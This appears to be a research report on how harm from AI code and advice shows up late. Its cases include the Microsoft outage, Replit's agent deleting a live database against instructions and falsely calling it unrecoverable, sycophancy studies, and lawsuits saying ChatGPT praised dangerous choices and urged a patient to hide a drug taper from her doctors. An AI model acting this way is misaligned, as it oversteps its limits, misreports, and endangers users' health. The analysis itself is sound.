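On 12 and 13 November 2026, a worldwide failure of Microsoft 365 left most affected users unable to open their mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* report an unusually detailed explanation published by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive.

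| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Microsoft begins to deploy a fix for its networking gateways, the servers that pass on users' requests. The fix contains a defect. |
| July to November | The fix reaches gateways worldwide over several weeks and causes no visible problem for more than three months. |
| 11 November | An unrelated issue puts nearly 14% of the gateway servers' capacity out of service. |
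| About 15 hours before the outage | Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switches to the same gateways. |
| 12 November, 16:20 UTC | The outage begins at the busiest time of day in the United States. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers stop responding. |
| 13 November, 16:10 UTC | Microsoft records the end of the active impact. |

The defect caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, and the others have to wait. With light traffic the waits are short, but with enough traffic new requests arrive faster than the server can clear the old ones, and eventually the server stops responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they had mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores, and different traffic.

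According to Lamanna, the missing capacity would have done no harm alone, and switching Teams traffic between gateways is a routine precaution. Together they put enough load on the servers to trigger the defect. With 14% of the capacity gone, each remaining server carried about 16% more traffic even before the Teams traffic arrived. When a server failed, its traffic moved to the others. If all the traffic had continued, each server would have faced five times its normal load once only a fifth of them were left. Microsoft partitions its network to contain such failures, but a separate issue prevented this safeguard from working.

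Microsoft found no sign of an attack. Its explanation, as ITPro and IBTimes UK report it, does not list AI as a cause, and neither article mentions who or what wrote the July fix. The case is still a useful comparison because the failure could have happened without AI. An ordinary repair introduced a latent defect, tests under the wrong conditions missed it, and several manageable problems coincided, much as Perrow described for industrial plants. An investigator who found the same sequence after an outage in AI-written code could not conclude from that alone that AI was responsible.

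The outage came 104 to 134 days after the first deployment in July, so even researchers who followed the fix for three months would have counted it as a success.

The age of the defect made recovery harder. Engineers can usually undo a recent faulty update by going back to the previous version, but Microsoft's normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change from months earlier. One likely reason is that going back to the software of early July would also have removed later improvements and security fixes. Engineers instead had to write an update that restored the older connection-handling code, install it on groups of servers and restart them. Servers that came back failed again under the backlog of requests, so the engineers had to restore traffic gradually.

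Judged by earlier measurements, this failure was sudden, since Microsoft had observed no problem for more than three months. Measurements of how long tasks waited for the lock, especially on the newest machines, might have given an earlier warning. If those waits had been lengthening since July, the measurements would have shown a gradual decline before customers noticed anything.

### Replit's deleted database

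The harm from a failure of Replit's online coding agent was almost immediate. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin wrote publicly that the agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building, although he had told it to make no further changes. Lemkin later restored the data, despite incorrect messages from the agent that it was unrecoverable.

The agent deleted the live data by running a command that nobody had checked, not through a latent defect in the application's code. Closer review of the code would therefore not have prevented the deletion, but denying the agent permission to delete live data, or requiring a person to approve such commands, would have. Lemkin also knew at once which action had caused the damage, whereas engineers facing a months-old defect have to search through thousands of changes, many made by people who have forgotten them or left the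 company.

An immediate failure like this is much more likely to become a well-known AI incident than a delayed one because its cause is easy to see. Code that Devin wrote without a timeout in 2024 could stop a service in 2027, and the company might report only that an outside server had failed.

### What it takes to blame unreviewed AI code

To say that unreviewed AI code caused an outage is to make several claims at once. A convincing report would need evidence for each:

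- It identifies the faulty change, with the dates on which somebody wrote it, released it and first saw harm.
- It shows that the change was necessary for the failure. Engineers might reproduce the outage under the same load with the change in place, then show that it does not occur without it. The report also names the other conditions that contributed.
- It shows that an AI tool produced the faulty lines themselves. The tool's own logs are the best evidence, and a co-author line on a squashed commit is not enough.
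- It records who examined the change before release, whether they knew that part of the program, and what they looked at.
- It gives some reason to think that a competent review would have found the error. Investigators who already know the answer tend to find it obvious, so a fairer test is to mix the change with several harmless ones and give them to engineers who haven't heard about the outage.

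The defect in Microsoft's July fix caused trouble only with certain traffic on powerful machines. A careful reviewer might well have approved the fix, and a better load test would have been more likely to find the defect. Even if nobody had reviewed the fix, the missing review would not necessarily be to blame.

| Case | Faulty change identified | AI produced it | Competent review beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
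| Amazon outages | Not publicly | Amazon denies that AI-generated code was involved | Standard reviews existed; details not public |
| Microsoft outage | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Replit deletion | Yes, a command | Yes | None |
| Snowflake flaw | Yes | Probably not | Disputed automated check; human review unclear |
| n8n-workflows flaw | Yes | Probably, from a co-author line | Not stated |
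| wolfSSL flaw | Yes | Yes, repeating a human design | Not stated |

Only the Replit case clearly combines AI output, missing review and actual harm, and there the harm was immediate. The Microsoft case has the best-documented delay but no evidence about AI. So none of these records documents a delayed outage caused by unreviewed AI code. Such outages may still have happened, but companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to recognise one.

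Companies could supply the missing evidence by recording which tool wrote each change and who read it. This takes little effort on the day of the merge, but the record may be impossible to reconstruct a year later. Companies should keep the same record for changes written by people, and publish outages caused by either kind of change in the same form, so that AI isn't blamed merely because it writes most of the code.

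## Experiments and clinical measurements on AI advice

Advice has no commit history, so researchers usually have to create their own records. They give volunteers a chatbot, save the conversations and ask what the volunteers decided. Hospitals are an exception, because many already record how often each doctor finds a disease. Most experiments measure a decision made within the hour, and a few follow up with participants some weeks later.

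### A capable model and the person using it

Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help the public decide what to do about symptoms. The study had 1,298 lay participants and ten medical scenarios, and some participants used one of three language models. The models did well when they answered alone. But according to the revised text of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), people who used them were no better than a control group at choosing the right level of care, such as staying at home or going to hospital. They were worse than the control group at identifying the relevant conditions.

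Bean and colleagues attribute the gap partly to users giving the models incomplete information and partly to their difficulty in using the models' suggestions. Someone without medical training who has a severe headache may not mention a stiff neck, because they don't know it matters. If the chatbot then lists several possible causes, the user still has to pick one. Errors at each step compound. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it has the key facts and never without them, users supply those facts 60% of the time, and they recognise the right suggestion 70% of the time. They would then reach the correct answer in 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38%, of cases.

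Medical training does not necessarily close the gap between how well a model does alone and how well people do with its help. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well alone. A model's exam score is therefore a poor guide to the results when people act on its answers.

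Bean and colleagues measured immediate choices about imaginary patients, so their results do not measure delayed harm. A wrong decision to stay at home might do no harm because the illness passes, or it might be fatal a week later. Real patients can also change their minds when they feel worse, which the participants could not do.

### Chatbots that agree too readily

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users more than is warranted. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models and then tested its effect on 2,405 people.

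The researchers first gave the models three sets of text: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. The models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, and no rate can be 49% higher than zero. For the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a difference of 48 points. The models endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

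The Reddit result, an average endorsement rate of 51%, may overstate the models' bias towards the user. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers people had condemned, so every mistake a model made counted as excessive agreement. A model that judged disputes badly but without favouring anyone would also have excused many of these writers. Testing the same models on posts whose writers people had cleared would show how much of the 51% is bias towards the user. The models, tested between March and August 2025, are also old by now. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, list them as GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models.

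The three experiments on people compared agreeing and disagreeing replies. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either excused or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. The table gives the average difference in ratings between those who received agreement and those who received criticism.

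| Experiment | Participants | How right they felt | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

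The experiments had no neutral group, so the difference could come from agreement making people surer of themselves, criticism making them humbler, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took neutral replies as agreement. A group that used no chatbot would have been a more useful comparison for someone deciding whether to ask one. The researchers also measured responses straight after the exchange, so nobody knows whether the participants still felt the same a week later or ever made the apology.

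### Accepting incorrect advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving people correct advice in some cases and incorrect advice in others, then checking how closely their judgements follow it. The imagined disputes fit this design if one treats the Reddit verdict as correct. Every participant had the facts of the dispute and was randomly assigned a reply that agreed or disagreed with that verdict. People who read the incorrect reply rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right, so they did not simply use the facts to overrule it.

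The second experiment suggests that this may not be a bias towards machines in particular. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the replies were the same. Participants trusted the supposedly human replies more and rated them higher, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling users that advice comes from an AI may therefore not protect them. The greater danger could be that chatbots endorse users much more often than people do.

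An AI adviser can make doctors more accurate overall even if automation bias leads them to accept some of its mistakes. Suppose doctors judge 80% of scans correctly on their own, 90% when an AI gives them the right answer, and 50% when it gives them the wrong one. If the AI is right on 90% of scans, the doctors will be right on 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%, or 86%. If the AI is right on less than 75% of scans, they would do better without it. Its accuracy could fall below that level unnoticed as a hospital's patients or equipment change, because the doctors would still agree with it most of the time. A second doctor who used the same AI would tend to miss the same cases.

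### How agreement could prevent a second opinion

Cheng and colleagues' results suggest how an agreeable chatbot could make people less likely to consult anyone else, although the study did not measure whether participants did so. People often seek a second opinion because they are unsure, and agreement left participants more certain. The agreeing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which might have raised doubts. Participants who received agreement rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the same source with similar questions.

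Suppose a tenant wants to stop paying rent because the heating is broken, but suspects that this may be illegal. That doubt might lead him to call an advice line. If a chatbot wrongly tells him the plan is reasonable, he may stop doubting it and not call, then discover the mistake months later when the landlord starts eviction proceedings.

Users probably would not recognise a chatbot's flattery. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated agreeing and disagreeing chatbots as equally objective. The agreeing chatbots rarely told users outright that they were right and more often used neutral, academic-sounding language. Asking a second chatbot may not help much, because all 11 models tested endorsed users more often than people did.

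The experiments concerned personal disputes, where there is often no single right answer. Some evidence suggests that the problem extends to medicine. Business Standard describes an April 2026 *Nature* study in which five models trained to sound warmer did worse on medical knowledge and more often endorsed false beliefs. To test the effect on second opinions directly, researchers could offer participants a free conversation with a human expert after the chat and count how many in each group accept.

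### What people did with advice two to three weeks later

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) investigated what people do after such a conversation ends. For this trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, 2,302 British adults chatted with GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model received different instructions for each group. A ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

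Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. The share was higher when the model had personal information about them (77.7%) than when it did not (73.6%). More than 60% reported following the advice even when it concerned consequential steps that were hard to reverse.

These figures may overstate the chatbot's influence. They rely on participants' own reports, and 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed advice, so part of the 75.6% may reflect how easily people say yes to such a question. The trial also does not show that people acted without checking, because the researchers measured whether participants followed the advice but not whether they asked someone else first. Participants had been told to treat the advice with caution, and some may have done so.

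Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep and anxiety into one measure of well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice felt better than people who did not, but this was equally true in the hobby group, so people who follow advice may be more likely to improve anyway.

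In every group, roughly 6–8% of participants had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up. Without the hobby group as a control, someone might have blamed the personal advice for this.

This is reassuring about ordinary conversations, but the trial could not have measured the harm from bad advice, because a second AI model checked each reply and GPT-4o replaced any flagged as harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The filter was trained on ratings by professionals, who often disagreed about how harmful a reply was. It was also better suited to catching advice that sounds dangerous than advice that sounds sensible but is wrong for a particular person, which is the kind most likely to contain a latent error.

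Three weeks is also a short time for detecting delayed harm. About 1,950 of the people who returned had discussed a personal problem, so roughly 1,470 followed the advice. Suppose that 1% of these, about 15 people, acted on advice with a hidden error that causes harm only when some random event happens, and that this event happens once a year on average. Fewer than one of them, on average, would have come to harm within three weeks, and the average well-being score would not have changed.

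### Whether doctors detect less without AI

Doctors who use AI every working day have far more opportunity to become dependent on it than people who use a chatbot once. Unlike the programmers who were learning a new library, these doctors may lose skills that took years to acquire.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to examine the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer afterwards.

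Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas during colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the drop is real, then for every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, about 60 more patients go home with no adenoma found. These patients would notice nothing that day, and any resulting cancer might appear years later.

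The objections to blaming AI concern the study's before-and-after design. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign AI at random and had no comparison group of centres without it, so the season, some other change at the centres, or a different mix of patients could have lowered the detection rate. Differences in age probably don't explain the whole drop. In Norwegian data on a similar measure, each additional five years of age multiplied the odds of a finding by about 1.17, so the Polish patients would have had to be about ten years younger in the second period to account for it. A change in why patients were examined is harder to rule out, because doctors find growths far more often in patients who return for surveillance than in those with symptoms. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors and still found lower odds of detection after exposure to AI, but they could adjust only for what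 they had recorded.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to a screen that marks suspicious areas and look less carefully without it, though they still can. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used computer-aided detection. Attention should recover soon after a hospital switches the AI off, while lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

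### A Norwegian trial with a different result

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is easier to measure than adenoma detection because it doesn't require a laboratory examination.

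| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Without AI, before | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | – | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, afterwards against before | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.53–0.89 | 0.76–1.12 | 0.79–1.34 |

An odds ratio below 1 means doctors were less likely to find something afterwards. Neither Norwegian group changed significantly. Among the experienced doctors, three had a lower rate at the end and three had a higher one.

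The inexperienced doctors seem to have improved from 31.9% to 36.3%, but their odds ratio is close to 1 because it adjusts for differences between doctors. Three of the seven had below-average rates from the start and did only 56 of the 476 procedures in the last phase, which raised the group's average. A similar change in who did the unaided procedures could lower an average without any doctor getting worse, which is another possibility to check in a study like the Polish one.

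Pedersen and colleagues' trial differs from Budzyń and colleagues' study because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when their unaided work was measured, while the Polish doctors were still using it in some colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they paid little attention to its alerts, they had little chance to become dependent on them.

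The trial also cannot rule out a moderate loss of skill. The confidence interval for experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors gained up to two years of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI, and no comparison group trained without AI. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, but it has the same limitation. These studies make a large, lasting loss of skill less likely than the Polish figures alone suggested, but they do not settle whether doctors do worse without AI while they are in the habit of using it.

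If doctors get worse, neither trial shows whether it happens gradually. Both compare averages over whole periods, so a slow decline and a sudden drop in the first week could give the same result. Monthly rates for each doctor could distinguish these, but the rate for a doctor who does 30 colonoscopies a month would vary a lot by chance.

### How long a trial would need to run

Some recent trials of AI conversations last longer than a single session, so they can show whether an early benefit persists, which a one-day experiment cannot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users improved their mood by about 2.5 percentage points more per conversation than one designed to avoid one. This benefit shrank as the conversations continued, and users'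 psychological and social health did not improve.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a ten-day trial with a follow-up after a month. People who reflected on their careers with a GPT-4o agent ended the programme less committed to their career plans than people who did the same exercises in a written journal. Their weaker commitment might be the start of a harm, or it might spare them an unsuitable career, and it could take years to find out which. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a well-being app for students. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which longer exposure to sycophantic advice affected people's satisfaction with their social lives.

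A trial designed to detect delayed harm would have to be much larger as well as longer. If following unchecked advice raised a person's chance of a serious problem within a year from 0.5% to 1%, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They would also have to keep participants from dropping out. Luettgau and colleagues lost only about 5% of theirs in two to three weeks, but losing 5% of those remaining every three weeks would leave about 41% after a year. People who had been harmed might be the least likely to reply.

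Researchers could study the harm from unchecked AI advice by varying who gets the advice checked, since they cannot ethically give people dangerous advice and wait to see what happens. A company that runs a chatbot could offer a free call with a pharmacist to a randomly chosen half of the users who ask about medicines, while the other half receive the usual reply. With the users' consent, researchers could compare hospital admissions in the two groups over several years, without relying on anyone to notice the harm or connect it with the advice.

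To study the effects on doctors, hospitals could introduce AI at different times, in random order, and have everyone work without it for a few days each month. Researchers could use the hospitals that don't yet have AI to measure how detection rates change without it. In countries with a national cancer register, they could later count the patients who developed bowel cancer after a colonoscopy that found nothing.

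## Cases of delayed harm from AI advice

Case reports and lawsuits can record what happened to one person between a chatbot's answer and an injury weeks or months later, which few experiments have done. Nearly all of them concern people who were harmed, because doctors publish case reports to warn colleagues and lawyers write complaints to win damages. The medical reports are at least based on examinations and laboratory tests. A complaint gives one side's version, though it may quote the conversations at length.

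### Two published medical reports

| | Bromide instead of table salt | Double vision after a heart procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | ChatGPT apparently named bromide as a substitute for chloride | ChatGPT said that vision problems can follow the procedure and usually pass |
| Action | The man ate sodium bromide for three months | The man stayed at home |
| First sign of harm | Acne, tiredness, poor sleep, unsteadiness and thirst, then paranoia | A third episode, about 24 hours later |
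| Discovery | Blood tests and a call to poison control | Examination in hospital |
| Missed check | Asking a doctor or pharmacist before the first dose | Seeing a doctor at the second episode |

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt. In hospital he began to hallucinate and tried to escape, so the doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, about 230 times the top of the normal range.

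No single dose had to be dangerous, because bromide builds up in the body when taken daily. Its half-life is about 12 days in people who eat a normal amount of salt. At that rate, the amount in the body reaches half its final level after 12 days and 82% after 30, and it levels off at nearly 18 times the daily dose. The kidneys clear bromide more slowly when the diet contains little chloride, and the man was avoiding chloride. If that doubled the half-life, the amount in his body would still have been rising after three months, towards about 35 times the daily dose.

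His blood bromide level was high enough to explain the illness, though other people have had much higher levels. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, a review for the European Food Safety Authority, describes infants who fell ill at 890–1,230 milligrams per litre and an adult who survived 12,224.

Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* explains that common laboratory tests for chloride can register bromide as chloride. The man's chloride reading was 126, well above the normal maximum of 108, although he had been eating as little chloride as he could. If he had ordered this test himself to check on his diet, he might have decided to cut down further, which could have made things worse. His doctors recognised the error because the other substances in his blood did not fit the result.

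The evidence that bromide caused the man's psychosis is strong. His symptoms faded as his blood chemistry returned to normal, and he was still well without the antipsychotic two weeks after he left hospital. ChatGPT's role is less certain because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning.

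Live Science writes that the chatbot suggested replacing table salt with sodium bromide. Eichenberger and colleagues say only that the man had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The answer may therefore have been correct for cleaning and wrong only as dietary advice. A pharmacist who knew the man planned to eat it would have stopped him. OpenAI told Live Science in 2025 that its safety teams were working to reduce such risks and train its products to encourage users to seek professional advice.

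The other case involved a delayed diagnosis rather than a harmful substance. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man in Switzerland who had repeated spells of double vision in the days after a procedure to correct his heart rhythm. The double vision turned out to be a sign of a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. The symptoms pass, but the risk of a full stroke is higher for the next few days.

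The doctor who did the procedure told the man that the first episode was a harmless after-effect, and to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it happened again. When it did, he asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after such a procedure. He already suspected a stroke but hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. ChatGPT replied that it was possible and usually temporary, and told him to inform his doctor. Relieved, he stayed at home until a third episode the next day, when he called an ambulance.

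When Saenger and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbances after this procedure could be a stroke, it said they could and told the user not to delay seeking care. The patient had left out the word "stroke", which would have changed the answer. Bean and colleagues' volunteers similarly gave chatbots incomplete information about their symptoms.

The report's title says ChatGPT caused the delay, but a doctor had already called the symptoms harmless. Both the doctor and the chatbot had also told the man to get medical advice. ChatGPT's answer probably made it easier for him to do what he already wanted. He later called it "valuable, precise and understandable" and the doctor's explanation "partly incomprehensible".

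He also recovered completely. Scans showed no recent stroke, and the hospital changed his medication and sent him home after two days. The delay had left him less protected against a stroke for a day. If such a delay led to a stroke in two of every 100 patients, the other 98 would be unharmed, and those whose symptoms never returned would probably think the chatbot had been right.

### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

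Both lawsuits below concern GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since withdrawn from its consumer app. The table gives the plaintiffs' account.

| | Scott Winters | Bowen Wan |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | June 2025: ChatGPT blames his dizziness on his nervous system and tells him to rest at home | January 2026: ChatGPT writes a schedule for stopping her epilepsy drug in about 25 days |
| Action | He spends about five weeks mostly in a recliner | She follows the schedule and takes her last dose on about 10 February |
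| First sign of harm | Uncertain, because the dizziness itself may have come from small blood clots | Confusion, lost time and sensations like those of earlier seizures |
| Discovery | 13 July 2025: a hospital finds large clots in both lungs | 14 February 2026: discovery of her body, about two days after her death |
| Missed check | Seeing a doctor, as people around him urged | Asking her neurologist, or having the blood test that she declined |

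Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers wrote, ChatGPT at first advised him to consult a professional when he asked about his health. In October 2024, it told him to see a healthcare provider about a numb thigh. As he used it more, these reminders became rarer and then disappeared. If this is accurate, testing a few single answers in 2024 would have given a much better impression of ChatGPT than Winters's later conversations justified.

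He became dizzy at home on 4 June 2025 and again on 8 June, while preaching. ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and said he was already doing 90% of what a specialist clinic would recommend. Later it told him his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes. It also described tenderness in his groin as nothing dangerous. Hours later, on the morning of 13 July, he called an ambulance because he had chest pain and shortness of breath. He had a massive pulmonary embolism, meaning blood clots were blocking arteries in his lungs.

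Tech Justice Law reports that the hospital doctors concluded Winters's embolism had developed because he moved too little. If so, the advice to rest did harm gradually, as each day in the recliner added to the risk. But the doctors also thought smaller embolisms might have caused his earlier dizziness. In that case he was already ill when he asked about it, and the harm came from the five-week delay in diagnosis, as with the Swiss patient. Both could be true if small clots came first and lying still produced more. Winters stresses the missed diagnosis, saying in a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* that he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks.

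Human checks had failed him too. Several doctors had dismissed his earlier health problems, which was one reason he turned to the internet. The emergency workers who examined him after the sermon said he appeared stable, which may have reassured him as much as any chatbot did. He also says he was too dizzy to move around much, so he might have spent those weeks in the recliner whatever ChatGPT told him.

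But he did have chances to get a better answer. His wife is a registered nurse, and he told ChatGPT that people in his church thought he was "crazy for not going to the hospital". ChatGPT called his decision "incredibly brave". In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this sort of agreement made people surer of themselves. He kept relying on ChatGPT after the diagnosis. The day after the embolism, according to the complaint, it was helping him plan how to avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended.

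OpenAI's position is that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day. In November 2025 she learned that Amazon would lay her off, and she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would spoil her job interviews. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026), her parents allege that ChatGPT then wrote her a day-by-day schedule for reducing the dose to zero, and at times encouraged her to keep it from her doctors. She died during the taper, and her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026.

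Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told the New York Times that with her medical history he would not have considered reducing the dose at all. Ordinary proofreading would not have found this error, because a schedule that lowers a dose in steps looks careful, and a friend could have confirmed that the numbers added up. Only someone who knew her history could have reviewed the plan competently, and ChatGPT had allegedly advised her not to tell such people.

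Wan already trusted the chatbot's advice about medication before the schedule. Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that Wan had once asked whether she could cut her antidepressant pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT answered that she "absolutely" could, and that some doctors tolerated this as a "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told the New York Times that they had never heard the term. No serious harm seems to have followed, which may have made the next such answer easier to believe.

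In the weeks before her death, Wan expressed concern about reducing the drug on at least 158 occasions, according to a New York Times count cited in Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). She also declined a blood test that would have shown how far her level of the drug had fallen, and ChatGPT reportedly praised her for it. On 11 February, in her last exchange with the chatbot, she asked about a headache, and it replied that the headache was a harmless part of her brain's recovery. She died on about 12 February.

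The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Doctors make this finding when someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and they cannot find another cause, and it does not require evidence of a final seizure. The lamotrigine in her blood was about one fifth of the lowest level that normally controls seizures, which confirms that she had largely stopped taking the drug.

OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". It said an older version of ChatGPT was involved and that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent help.

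In late October 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reported that OpenAI had not yet answered the Wan complaint in court. The parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit, because its published rules for its models forbid reproducing copyrighted text even if the user insists, while its guidance on medical advice is weaker. In another lawsuit, David Rosenthal, 39, of Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and instructed him on doses. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), he says he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it.

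Court rulings may never settle whether the advice caused these injuries. In three unrelated lawsuits over a Florida shooting, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT cannot count as a product, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Winters's claims include product liability, and a court that accepted the same argument in his case could reject that claim without deciding what made him ill. A settlement would also leave the cause undecided.

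### When somebody else checks the work

In all four medical cases, illness or death exposed the problem. Opposing lawyers usually find errors in court filings sooner, because they have a reason to look for them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief in New York on 1 March 2023 that cited several decisions ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers told the court on 15 March that they could not find these decisions. The judge demanded copies, and in June he imposed a fine of $5,000.

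Anyone with access to a legal database could have checked the cases in minutes. The lawyer who had done the research instead asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered that it was. His opponents discovered the problem 14 days after the filing. If they hadn't, the judge might have relied on an invented precedent, and other lawyers could then have cited his decision.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about invented citations and similar AI errors. It is good evidence that the problem did not end with *Mata*. But a case enters the database only after someone has noticed the error and a court has dealt with it, so we can't tell from it how many false citations nobody looked up. The database also favours errors that are easy to prove. An opponent can establish in a few minutes that a decision does not exist, but may not notice that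 a chatbot has misinterpreted a real decision without reading it closely.

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of its system for penalising welfare recipients. The consulting firm Deloitte had written the review under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, and the press reported the errors in August. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version, published in early October, that it had used a generative AI tool. The firm also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the review's findings and recommendations had not changed.

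Rudge could find the errors because he knew the field and the department had put the report on its website. If the department had kept the report internal, the next reader might have been an official with no reason to doubt a footnote. Checking the references also would not have shown whether the analysis was right.

A simple calculation shows how much a later reader matters. Suppose an error would do harm at a random time, once a year on average, and an opponent would independently find it after two weeks on average. The rates are 1 and 26 a year, or 27 together, so the average wait until either happens is about 13 days. The opponent finds the error before it does harm in 26 cases out of 27. If no one is looking, the average wait is a year, and only the harm reveals the error.

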